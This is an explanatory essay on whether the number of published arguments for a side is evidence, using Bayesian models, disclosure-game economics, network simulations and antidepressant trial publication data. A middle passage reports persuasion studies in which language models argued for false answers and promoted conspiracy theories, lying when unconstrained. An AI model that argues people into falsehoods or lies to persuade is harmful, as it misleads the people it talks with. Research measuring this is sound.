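# Is the number of published arguments evidence about which side is right?

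## When a count of arguments tells you something

On many disputed questions, one side has published far more arguments than the other. Whether that imbalance is evidence about who is right is partly a question for epistemology, the study of what people have reason to believe, and partly one for probability theory, which gives rules for changing an opinion when new evidence comes in. The question matters in practice because few readers can work through a whole literature. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works, or whether God exists, sees that there are many arguments long before being able to weigh each one, and is influenced by the number.

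A reader looks into a question with two possible answers, A and B, and finds ten arguments for A and two for B. An argument here is any published reason for accepting one of the answers. It may be based on a new observation, or it may be conceptual, based on reasoning about how things must or may work. The argument count is the number of distinct arguments for a side, so five essays that make the same point add one to it. The imbalance is the difference between the two counts, in this case eight. Should that imbalance move the reader towards A, and if so, how far?

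The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if A is right than if B is right. If a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 for A and then sees something eight times as probable if A is right as if B is right, the new odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1 in favour of A. A ratio below 1 moves the reader towards B, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The ratios of independent observations multiply.

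Arguments have likelihood ratios, just as measurements do. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) defines an argument's strength as how much it rationally changes a person's beliefs, so a strong argument by that definition has a likelihood ratio far from 1. A count of arguments has its own likelihood ratio. For a split of ten to two, it is the probability of that split if A is right divided by its probability if B is right. Both probabilities depend on how people came to write the arguments and how the arguments reached the reader.

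### The hired arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrated the difficulty with a story in 2007. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. Some signs help show which box holds it, but none is perfectly reliable. For instance, boxes with diamonds bear a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. The owner of box B wins the bidding, and the arguer then lists true facts in B's favor (it has a blue stamp, and it is the lighter of the two) while leaving out every sign that points to A.

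Each of those facts is evidence. Boxes with blue stamps are more likely to contain diamonds, even when a paid arguer points out the stamp. But the arguer's choice of side is not evidence, because the bidding settled it before the arguer had looked at any of the signs. The arguer would have announced "box B" even if the diamond had been in A, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yudkowsky allows one exception, when owners know something about their boxes and bid accordingly. The bids, and therefore the choice of side, then reflect some of that knowledge.

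In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers what a buyer should do when they cannot inspect the boxes and have only the arguer's word. If the buyer gives every true statement the weight it would have if nothing had been hidden or selected, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can produce any belief. He argues that the buyer should apply Bayes' rule to the fact that an arguer who picks facts in a particular way chose to mention box B's blue stamp, rather than to the stamp alone. The *Filtered Evidence* entry on the forum LessWrong defines the term as evidence somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

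An example with coins shows how much the selection can matter. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works out what a listener should conclude. Each head is twice as likely if the coin is biased towards heads. If the reporter had planned to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, for a bias towards heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, which lowers the odds by a factor of 128, to 1 to 16.

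Davis points out that selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows the reporter's rule for choosing what to report, but it can badly mislead one who is mistaken about the rule. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips still yield about a hundred tails, enough for someone to argue that the coin favours tails. Similarly, the wrong side of a big enough question can fill a book with true statements.

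Courts deal with the problem by hearing two arguers, so that someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. He is less hopeful about questions with many sides, or with answers that nobody has thought of yet. The two arguers also need roughly comparable means, which is easy to miss in the courtroom example. A defence lawyer with an afternoon to prepare will not find as much as a prosecutor with a year.

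### Weak evidence rather than none

The pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a hired arguer's case, taken as a whole, is still some evidence. Making a convincing case takes work, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. A convincing case is therefore more likely to exist if the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. An arguer for box B who can cite the stamp, the weight and a rattle gives the buyer some evidence for that box, while one who can cite nothing better than the quality of the hinges gives the buyer evidence against it.

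The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2019 post on Econlib that a reader who receives an article in favour of a claim should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than expected. If it is weaker, the reader should believe the claim less, and less still if the author is brilliant, since a brilliant author would have found better evidence had it existed. Commenters objected that people rarely make the best case they can, and that they stay silent for reasons such as the social consequences of being on the unpopular side. These objections are fair when applied to friends who share links, but they don't refute the principle, because both concern what the reader should have expected.

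The reply by dkl9 depends on the assumption that the true side is easier to argue for. The essayist Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, expresses this idea by calling logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of the people who are right, whereas violence and rhetoric serve both sides equally well. He limited the claim to ideal conditions, which he conceded may never occur. Davis makes a similar but milder assumption, that wrong theories have some valid arguments in their favour and less wrong theories have more.

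### A model with search effort

A small model with invented rates can illustrate these remarks numerically. Supporters of A put eA units of search effort (time and money spent looking for arguments) into their side, and supporters of B put in eB. Each unit of effort yields on average q arguments if the side is right and r if it is wrong, with q greater than r. Arguments turn up at random, so the counts follow the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of arguments is m, the probability of finding exactly n is mⁿ × exp(−m) / n!.

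If A is right, the expected counts are q × eA for A and r × eB for B. If B is right, they are r × eA and q × eB. Write nA and nB for the counts the reader actually finds. Dividing the probability of those counts in the first case by their probability in the second, the factorials and the powers of eA and eB cancel, which leaves

likelihood ratio for A = (q/r)^(nA − nB) × exp(−(eA − eB)(q − r))

The first factor raises the odds on A for its lead in arguments, and the second lowers them for the extra effort that went into getting that lead. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.1, ten units of effort produce two arguments for a true answer and one for a false answer. Each argument in A's lead then doubles the odds on A, and each extra unit of effort cuts them by about a tenth, so roughly seven units of extra effort cancel one argument.

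The table applies this to the reader who found ten arguments for A and two for B.

| Search effort for A and B | Expected counts if A is right | Expected counts if B is right | What finding 10 and 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 10 and 5 | 5 and 10 | 256 to 1 for A |
| 50 and 10 | 10 and 1 | 5 and 2 | about 5 to 1 for A |
| 100 and 10 | 20 and 1 | 10 and 2 | about 32 to 1 for B |

If both sides put in equal effort, however much, there is no correction for effort, and A's lead of eight gives 2 to the eighth power, or 256 to 1, which is overwhelming by most standards. If A's supporters put in 100 units of effort and B's put in 10, the same arguments favor B. A's supporters should have found about twenty arguments if A were right, but they found ten, the number expected if A were wrong. B's supporters found two, the number expected if B were right. With these efforts, A would need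 a lead of 13 just to return the reader to his or her original odds. This is Caplan's comparison with what one expected to hear, applied to a whole literature instead of a single article.

A count of arguments is incomplete evidence unless the reader also knows how much effort each side put into finding them, and she seldom will. Suppose she thinks it equally likely, whichever side is right, that the efforts were 50 each or that they were 100 for A and 10 for B. Counts of ten for A and two for B favor A by 256 to 1 in the first case and B by 32 to 1 in the second. Averaging the probabilities of the counts over the two cases gives odds of about 3 to 1 for B, because these counts are fairly ordinary if B is right and A's supporters searched ten times as hard, and less likely if A is right, whatever the efforts were. With this much doubt about effort, a large lead can be very weak evidence for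 the side that has it, or even evidence for the other side.

### How much easier it is to argue for the truth

The model's result depends on the ratio q/r. If q equals r, both factors become 1 and the count is not evidence for either side, at any level of effort. If q is only slightly larger, say 0.11 against 0.10, a lead of eight arguments at equal effort multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 256. If the false side were easier to argue for on some subject, which Alexander has raised as a possibility, a lead at equal effort would be evidence against the side that had it.

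Nobody has measured how many good arguments an hour of searching yields for true and false claims. Persuasion experiments come close, since they measure how often arguing for each side succeeds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions with known answers, mostly in physics and probability, and then had an adviser argue for an answer in a short text chat. The researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, so each adviser was a hired arguer in Yudkowsky's sense. In the fourth experiment, human advisers who disagreed with their partners persuaded them 65% of the time when defending the true answer and 33% of the time when defending the false one. This roughly twofold difference happens to match the model's invented rates. Whether the advisers believed their own arguments made almost no difference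 to their overall success.

The language model GPT-5, in the same role, won 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for falsehood. With 78/63 in place of q/r, a lead of eight at equal effort is worth between 5 and 6 to 1. It remains uncertain whether the truth helps an AI system less than it helps a person, because the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the study's first experiment, which used questions on which people had little confidence in their own answers, an earlier model, GPT-4.5, won 76% of the time for the truth and 82% for falsehood, a gap well within chance. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were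 already right and sure of it, which made them hard to persuade otherwise.

True claims seem to have an advantage mainly where the audience can resist bad arguments, but readers fall back on counting when they can't. dkl9 similarly observed that someone who easily finds convincing arguments for falsehoods is "convinced by the wrong things". A count of published arguments may still be useful where referees and rivals know the subject well, because bad arguments are harder to get into print there and q/r ought to be higher.

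Whether a count of arguments tells you something also depends on how honest the arguers are. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a language model argue for it or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false, according to the researchers' fact-check. When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, with no significant difference in the size of the two effects. In a later study the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for them raised it by less than 5. Some of that drop came from conversations in which the model refused its assignment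 or ended up on the other side, but a smaller gap of about 3 points remained among comparable conversations where it did as asked.

Yudkowsky's arguer, who may omit facts but may not lie, is in the same position as the constrained model. The results suggest that such an arguer finds the true side easier to argue, but can still push people towards a false conclusion by selecting which true statements to make. A literature in which inventing evidence ends careers is presumably closer to this condition than to the unconstrained one, though how close will vary by field.

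### What the model takes for granted

The formula treats the arguments as independent. Ten arguments for A that all rest on one disputed premise are closer to one argument than to ten. If the reader decides that A's ten arguments are really three, A's lead over B falls from eight to one, and the equal-effort odds fall from 256:1 to 2:1. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the reader divides the arguments. Sinick (2013), in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, makes the best-known case for relying on the number of arguments, and that case depends mostly on independence. He lists six weak arguments that a degree in a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings, each with an objection that he gives an even chance of succeeding. If the objections were independent, all six would succeed only about once in 64 times. Sinick notices that some of them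 overlap and settles for roughly 90% confidence.

The model also simplifies by treating all arguments as equally strong. Each argument in A's lead multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a decisive demonstration counts no more than a loose analogy. The model also assumes that arguments never run out. If a question offers only a handful of points to either side, the last eighty of A's hundred units may have turned up nothing because there was nothing left to find, and adjusting for all of them overcorrects. Finally, the model assumes that everything found gets published, but an advocate may hold back weak arguments, and some studies are never published.

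The model's most consequential assumption may be that the effort on each side, eA and eB, is unrelated to which side is right. But people often join a side because they have looked at the question and found that side convincing. When they do, a lopsided division of effort is itself evidence, and its likelihood ratio should be multiplied in. If a split of 100 to 10 were 32 times as probable when A is right as when B is right, it would cancel the evidence for B in the table's last row. If A's supporters joined for the salary, or because they had held the belief since childhood, the split adds no evidence and the last row still favors B. To use a count well, then, a reader has to know why people joined each side as well as how many hours they put in.

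### When the reader can judge the arguments

The points above apply to a reader who sees little besides the counts. Someone who can follow the arguments is better placed, and Yudkowsky explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know it is night. Knowing about the sprinkler screens off knowing about the night because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

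Yudkowsky applies this to experts. Whether a claim is true affects what good arguments there are for it, and those arguments affect what experts believe, so a reader who knows the arguments fully has little left to learn from the experts' opinion. Similarly, the number of arguments is a rough proxy for their combined weight, and a reader who can judge that weight directly can ignore the number. Suppose she reads all twelve, judges them independent, and finds that A's ten are weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, while B's two have a ratio of 3 each. A's arguments multiply to about 2.6 and B's to 9, so the odds are about 3.5 to 1 for B, even though A has eight more arguments.

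The screening is never complete. Yudkowsky notes that a good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. For a similar reason, search effort still matters somewhat. If A's supporters spent a hundred units of effort and found nothing better than these ten weak arguments, their failure to find a strong one is further evidence about the question, which you can't get from reading the ten.

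Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore arguments one dislikes. Someone annoyed by an argument for the other side has usually followed the dispute for some time and already knows the best points for their own side. They therefore have no reason to imagine further evidence in their favour that the filter hid, and the unwelcome argument keeps its weight. The discount for filtering is largest for a newcomer who has heard only one side.

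## How many arguments a biased advocate must produce

A newcomer who has heard only one side knows that the advocate chose what to tell her, but she does not know what he left out. Economists have studied her position since at least the 1980s, using models in which an advocate can hide evidence but cannot invent it. In these models, the advocate works out what would persuade her, and she works out what he would have done if the truth had been against him. If she makes a few assumptions about what it takes him to produce an argument, she can then calculate how many to ask for.

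### Assuming the worst

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the reader knows which facts matter, knows what the party wants, and reasons well about its motives. Competition between interested parties, which is commonly believed to bring out this information, is then unnecessary, because such a reader assumes the worst about anything the party leaves out.

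Suppose used cars have inspection grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a seller can show a car's grade or keep quiet. A buyer might take silence to mean an average car, a 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s would then show their grades, so the silent sellers would have cars graded 1 to 3, which average 2. Once buyers realise this, sellers of 3s do better by showing their grades, and then sellers of 2s, until only the 1s stay hidden. Economists call this unravelling. If buyers assume from the start that silence means a 1, the same result follows immediately, because every seller with a better car has a reason to show its grade.

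The buyer can do this only because she knows that each car has a grade. The reader of a literature has no list of possible arguments, so she can't notice that one is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for such readers either. It does help when the parties' interests are opposed enough, because one side or the other will want to bring up each fact, as in a courtroom. The reader then doesn't need to be good at interpreting silence.

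All this assumes that both advocates already have the facts and lose nothing by presenting them. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) considered senders who lose something by disclosing what they know. Under some conditions, each sender reveals less when the others reveal more, and adding a sender can leave the reader worse off. Vaccari (2023) notes that a reader can rely on opposed parties when misreporting would hurt them enough to deter it, but that in many situations it would not.

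### An advocate who searches in private

People usually have to think of their arguments, and nobody else sees how long that took or what else they thought of. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model this in *Strategic Private Experimentation*. In one of their examples, a girl who wants to go to a party tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. This is true and has some bearing on whether the party is safe, but her parents may suspect that she also asked several other friends and got less helpful answers.

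In the model, the advocate's side is equally likely to be right or wrong at the start. The reader will do what the advocate wants only if she becomes confident enough, say 75%, that his side is right. He wants to persuade her whatever the truth is. Each search costs him a fixed amount and yields one argument, which points to the true side with a probability p between one half and 1. After each search he updates his own opinion and decides whether to go on. When he stops, he chooses which arguments to show the reader. He can't fake an argument or prove that he made no further searches.

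Felgenhauer and Schulte show that it is enough to study readers who are persuaded by n* favourable arguments but no fewer, because any other outcome in which persuasion sometimes succeeds has a counterpart of this form that is at least as good for both the reader and the advocate. There is also always an outcome in which nothing persuades the reader. She assumes that every argument she sees has a hidden argument against it, and the advocate, expecting this, doesn't search for arguments.

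The advocate needs n* arguments and must decide when to give up looking for them. If a search fails by turning up an argument for the other side, he becomes less confident that he is right and therefore less hopeful about the next search, and he still needs as many arguments as before. A success makes him more hopeful and leaves him one fewer to find. He therefore tolerates more failures after he has had some successes, but a long enough run of failures will make him give up unless he is already close to n*.

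An advocate who is wrong meets more failures and gives up more often, so advocates who produce n* arguments are disproportionately the ones who are right. Producing n* arguments is therefore evidence that an advocate is right, but only if he might have quit. If he would have kept searching through any number of failures, he would have reached n* whether or not he was right, and the reader should not change her view.

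The problem is hard because the reader can't see when the advocate stopped searching. Felgenhauer and Schulte contrast their model with a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which the advocate decides how much to search before he begins, much as supporters do in the effort model of the previous section. The reader in Henry's model can work out how many searches the advocate chose to make, and can then infer the number of failures from the number of successes. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the advocate decides as he goes along, so the reader can work out his plan but not how many searches he made.

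### Two arguments, three values

Suppose each search favours the true side with probability 0.75. A favourable argument is then three times as likely if the advocate is right as if he is wrong (0.75 against 0.25), so at face value two such arguments favour his side by 9 to 1 (3 × 3). That figure would be correct if the reader knew that the advocate had searched exactly twice.

Now suppose he stops searching once he has two favourable arguments or two failures. If he is right, his first two searches both succeed with probability 0.5625. He can also find two arguments in three searches by failing on the first or the second, and each of these sequences has a probability of about 0.141. His total chance of producing two arguments is about 0.844. If he is wrong, the same sum gives 0.0625 plus twice 0.047, or about 0.156. The likelihood ratio is 0.844 divided by 0.156, which is 5.4 to 1.

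If he would quit only at the sixth failure, he gets his two arguments with probability 0.999 when he is right and 0.555 when he is wrong, so the same two arguments now favor his side by only 1.8 to 1. The reader may see identical pages in all three cases, which differ only in how many failures he would have tolerated before giving up.

### Why higher stakes call for more arguments

The quitting points in that example are arbitrary, but in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model the advocate chooses when to quit based on how much persuading the reader is worth to him. This table gives the model's solutions for p = 0.75 at three levels of stakes, measured in units of the cost of one search. Each column is a number of arguments that the reader might demand.

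| Stakes | One argument | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 3 to 1 | no search | no search | no search | no search |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | no search | no search | no search |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 | no search |

If the reader demands only one argument, the advocate with stakes of 5 searches until he finds it. Even when he is sure that he is wrong, each search has a one in four chance of success, and a quarter of 5 is more than a search costs. A single argument from him is therefore worthless as evidence. If the reader demands two, he gives up when his first search fails, because the two successes he would still need are no longer worth the cost. If the first search succeeds, he continues until he finds the second argument, however long that takes. Only the result of his first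 search is evidence, so his two arguments together are worth one argument taken at face value. If she demands three, he doesn't start searching.

A reader who wants to be 75% confident needs a ratio of at least 3 to 1. She should ask for one argument when the stakes are 2.5 times the cost of a search, two when they are 5 times the cost and four when they are 9 times. Only the ratio of stakes to cost matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the stakes. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove more generally that as the stakes rise or the cost of a search falls, the smallest number of arguments that can persuade never falls, and neither does the largest number the advocate is willing to supply. They give the example of a small group of environmentalists, who can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence. Nobody searches if the stakes are less than twice the cost of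 a search, and no number of arguments persuades if searching is free.

With stakes of 9, a reader who demands three arguments will get them from 94% of advocates who are right and 44% of those who are wrong. If she demands four, the figures fall to 74% and 14%. She then accepts fewer wrong claims but rejects more right ones, so whether she should demand the fourth argument depends on which mistake would do her more harm.

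When p is close to one half, the truth is barely easier to argue for than falsehood, and a sceptical reader may not be able to correct for an advocate's bias by demanding more arguments. The advocate learns very little from his searches, so failures hardly discourage him. Felgenhauer and Schulte find cases of this kind in which any number the reader demands either keeps the advocate searching until he succeeds or stops him from starting.

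### Journals, page limits and authors who could have gone either way

Felgenhauer and Schulte also apply the model to a researcher who wants an editor to publish a surprising finding. Computers and the internet have made it easier to try out analyses, so an editor should now demand more supporting ones. They mention that the average article in the economics journal *Econometrica* grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to about 37 in 2009, and that appendices grew from roughly 6% of a paper to 21%. This fits their prediction, although papers can get longer for many other reasons. Language models make the search for supporting arguments even easier, because they can write arguments with very little human effort.

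Readers also have limited time. If a reader can take in at most N arguments, Felgenhauer and Schulte show that persuasion becomes impossible once the stakes reach N/(1 − p) times the cost of a search, because the advocate would then keep searching until he had N arguments even if he were sure he was wrong. With p at 0.75 and room for ten arguments, this happens when the stakes are 40 times the cost of a search. They suggest that restrictive standards of method can help. If a field accepts only certain kinds of argument, arguments become harder to find and regain some of their value. The same reasoning would explain why disciplines resist new methods, even good ones, since a new method gives authors one more thing to try in private.

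The model's advocate can gain from only one answer, but Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a researcher who can publish whichever answer he finds more support for. He searches until either side has n* arguments and then writes for that side. If n* is 2 and p is 0.75, the true side gets there first about 84% of the time, so his two arguments favor his side by 5.4 to 1. The ratio is the same for an advocate who would quit at the second failure, because both searches stop at the same point. But the advocate's arguments become weaker evidence when searching gets easier or the stakes rise, while this researcher's stay as strong. Three arguments from him favor his side by about 8.7 to 1 however much he wants to publish.

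When authors are ambitious and can easily search for arguments, the number of arguments is much weaker evidence in a field where only one conclusion gets an author published, paid or invited back, but only slightly weaker where they could have published the opposite conclusion on equal terms. This may be the model's most usable result for someone counting arguments in a real literature.

### Why a partisan concedes some points

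Advocates often mention a few points against their own side, which is puzzling if their aim is to persuade. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, cites an advertisement for the software dBase IV that admitted the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. She argues that advocates make such admissions because the reader does not know whether the expert is biased.

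In Dziuda's model, the expert has all the arguments on both sides, and the reader doesn't know how many there are. An honest expert reveals all of them, while a biased one reveals whatever will help his side. Since an honest expert would hardly ever have arguments for only one side, a biased expert who showed only favourable ones would reveal his bias. He therefore shows all the favourable arguments and some of the unfavourable ones.

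Suppose an expert has eight arguments in favour and six against, and he shows the eight along with two of the six. The reader should count the eight and ignore the two. Honest and biased experts both want to reveal every favourable argument, so she can be confident that there is no ninth. But she can't infer from the two how many he has held back. She also can't treat a larger number of concessions as a sign of honesty. If three concessions were more convincing than two, biased experts would make three, and three would stop being convincing. However, if his report is so balanced that it includes more opposing arguments than any biased expert would admit, she can conclude that he is honest and count everything.

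A reader may not know which side an expert favors. Dziuda finds that a long list of arguments for one side reveals the bias, and the reader can then treat the report as she would if she had known the bias from the start. If the expert offers only a few arguments, she can't tell which side's arguments he is hiding and should ignore the report. She does better if she knows the subject well enough to estimate how many arguments there ought to be. When she suspects bias, she may prefer a less knowledgeable expert because she can better estimate how many arguments he is hiding, even though he has seen fewer.

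The journal version, Dziuda (2011), adds that the biased expert persuades only if he reveals enough favourable arguments. Felgenhauer and Schulte reach the same conclusion in a different model. Their advocate must search for his arguments, and everyone knows he is biased, so he gains nothing by making concessions. In both models, a reader who counts arguments from partisan essays should give the author little credit for fairness for a few concessions, and should not treat the conceded points as a fair sample of the other side's arguments.

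### From one advocate to a community

Most literatures have many authors who read one another, and few of them set out to mislead. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* describes a simulation called NormAN that models such a community. The program first sets whether a hypothesis is true, for example that a patient has lung cancer. It then generates facts, such as whether the patient smokes or has an abnormal X-ray, with probabilities that depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Each simulated person, or agent, learns some of these facts and updates its belief in the hypothesis by Bayes' rule. In each round, an agent may pass one fact on to its neighbours in a social network. Agents never lie, never forget and never count the same fact twice. They all agree on what each fact implies, so any disagreement comes from knowing different facts.

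In the first set of simulations, discussion usually moved groups further in the direction they already leaned, whether for or against the hypothesis. Psychologists have observed the same shift in mock juries and citizen debates for decades. It happens in NormAN even though the agents have no motive to egg one another on. Facts are more likely to point towards the truth than away from it, so the facts that members haven't yet shared tend to support the way the group already leans. A field that grows more confident through discussion may simply be pooling what its members know.

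The second set of simulations compared rules for choosing which fact to share. When agents chose facts at random, or usually chose the one they had heard most recently, they all ended up with the same belief. When each agent shared only the fact that best supported its current position, their beliefs stayed scattered. Two camps formed, each repeating its strongest points, and weaker facts were no longer shared. Once an agent had shared its best fact with its neighbours, it had nothing new to tell them.

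These simulations measured how far apart beliefs ended up. A follow-up, *Rational Polarization* (Assaad and Hahn, 2024), gives a better idea of their accuracy. In it, ten agents in a group of fifty each received a different fact about a true hypothesis. The probability that the ten facts together gave the hypothesis varied from 50% to 99%. Under the random and recent-fact rules, every agent in every run reached the probability that all ten facts supported, as long as the network connected all the agents. The groups were therefore as accurate as the evidence allowed. They were nearly certain of the truth when the facts were conclusive, but when the facts were balanced they agreed on 50%, even though the hypothesis was true.

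Sharing only the best evidence did the most damage when the facts were balanced and each agent had just two neighbours. The agents' final beliefs then spread over about nine-tenths of the scale from 0 to 1. They spread over less than a tenth of it, close to the belief the full evidence supported, when each agent had 48 neighbours and the facts were nearly conclusive. Assaad and Hahn point out that nobody in the simulation acts in bad faith. Giving one's best argument is a sensible way to save time for both speaker and listener.

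Someone who counted the arguments in circulation would get a poor idea of what such a group knows. The camps repeat their strongest points, which should add nothing to a count of distinct arguments, and their weaker points never reach the person counting. Unlike the agents, real scholars get more credit for an argument that nobody has made before. That should bring more of the weaker arguments into print, particularly on the side with more people looking for something new to publish.

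### Arguments that contain no new facts

Agents in the NormAN model exchange facts, but many published arguments contain none. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an argument's content, which it calls a reason, from the link between premises and conclusion, which it calls a syllogism. A conceptual argument often contributes only the link, by showing that something else follows from what the reader already accepts.

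An ideal Bayesian learns nothing from an argument that only draws out what her beliefs already imply, so its likelihood ratio for her is 1. The rules of probability require her to be certain of everything that logic can prove and to give no statement a higher probability than its consequences, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. She is already certain, for example, that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and therefore not prime, but an ordinary person could learn this from being told the factors.

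Conceptual arguments can therefore inform only limited reasoners, which includes every human reader. To apply the models above to such arguments, we have to treat uncertainty about what follows from what as uncertainty about facts. Felgenhauer and Schulte explicitly do this. They count developing a theoretical model as a search, and they regard a deductive argument as imperfect evidence because its assumptions describe reality imperfectly. This seems reasonable for a thinker who tries one line of reasoning after another, but it makes some of the model's assumptions harder to defend. Searches in the model are independent once the truth is fixed, whereas conceptual arguments often share premises. The model also requires each search to favour the truth more often than not, which is hard to know on an abstract question, where people can't use observations to correct their mistakes.

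To correct fully for selection, a reader would need probabilities for everything the advocate might say under every possible state of the world. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published a result in 2020 that shows how demanding this is. In simplified form, it concerns a listener who believes that a speaker is honest and who can anticipate whatever the speaker will go on to say. If the speaker recites theorems of arithmetic one after another, the listener must lean towards every theorem before hearing it and, if her beliefs are consistent, lean against every statement that arithmetic refutes. A computer program with such beliefs could separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. The listener's beliefs must therefore be either inconsistent or impossible for any computer to calculate.

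In this example, it is hard to predict what the speaker will say even if the speaker hides nothing, and before the listener tries to allow for selection. Real readers have to use a rough model of the advocate, such as a guess about how many failures he would have tolerated. In the worked example, changing that guess from two failures to six cut the value of the same two arguments from 5.4 to 1.8.

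## Antidepressant trials: counting the studies nobody published

The reader in the previous section had to guess how many failures lay behind the arguments she saw, but for drug trials in the United States she can look the number up. A company that wants to sell a new drug there must register every trial it intends to rely on with the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must state in advance which outcome matters most and how it will analyse the data, then report the results that way. The FDA's files therefore include failed trials as well as successful ones, while most doctors see only the trials that journals publish.

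*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged a trial positive if the drug beat the placebo on the main outcome by more than chance would easily explain. The researchers called a trial questionable if it was neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because it showed no clear benefit on its main outcome but did well on several lesser ones. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer.

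| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same) | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. A count of the published articles would therefore have shown positive results outnumbering the rest by 45, when the margin across all the trials in the FDA's files was two.

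Eleven of the 48 positive articles described trials that the FDA had not judged positive. Nine left out the result for the main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better-looking result. The missing trials were about as large as the others, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. The researchers excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the missing trials may have appeared in those.

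When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs beat placebo. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. The side with more articles was therefore right that the drugs work, but it overstated their average benefit by about a third.

### What the number of trials adds

The effort model from the first section applies here if each trial is a unit of effort and each positive result is an argument. Suppose a reader is choosing between two hypotheses: that antidepressants are good enough for nine trials in ten to succeed, or that only half succeed. With n positive results from e trials, the formula becomes

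likelihood ratio for "nine in ten" = (0.9/0.5)ⁿ × exp(−0.4 × e)

| What the reader knows | Positive results | Trials | Expected if nine in ten succeed | Expected if half succeed | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the journals | 48 | 51 | 46 | 26 | about 2,500 to 1 for nine in ten |
| The journals and the number of trials | 48 | 74 | 67 | 37 | 4 to 1 for half |
| The FDA's files | 38 | 74 | 67 | 37 | about 1,400 to 1 for half |

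Learning that there were 74 trials is enough to reverse her conclusion, even if she still believes all 48 positive articles. The model is crude here because it allows a trial to produce more than one positive result. Treating each trial as a success or a failure gives much more extreme odds in all three rows, but each row still favors the same side.

A register also lets a reader draw conclusions from the absence of an article. If she had assumed that every registered trial without one had failed to show a benefit, she would have been right about 22 of the 23.

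### Newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of them as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as failures, six did not appear, and two appeared together in a single article that presented the combined result as positive. The share of failed trials that journals reported as failures was thus 47%, up from about a tenth for the older drugs. (The follow-up gives the older figure as 4 of 37, the original paper as 3 of 36.)

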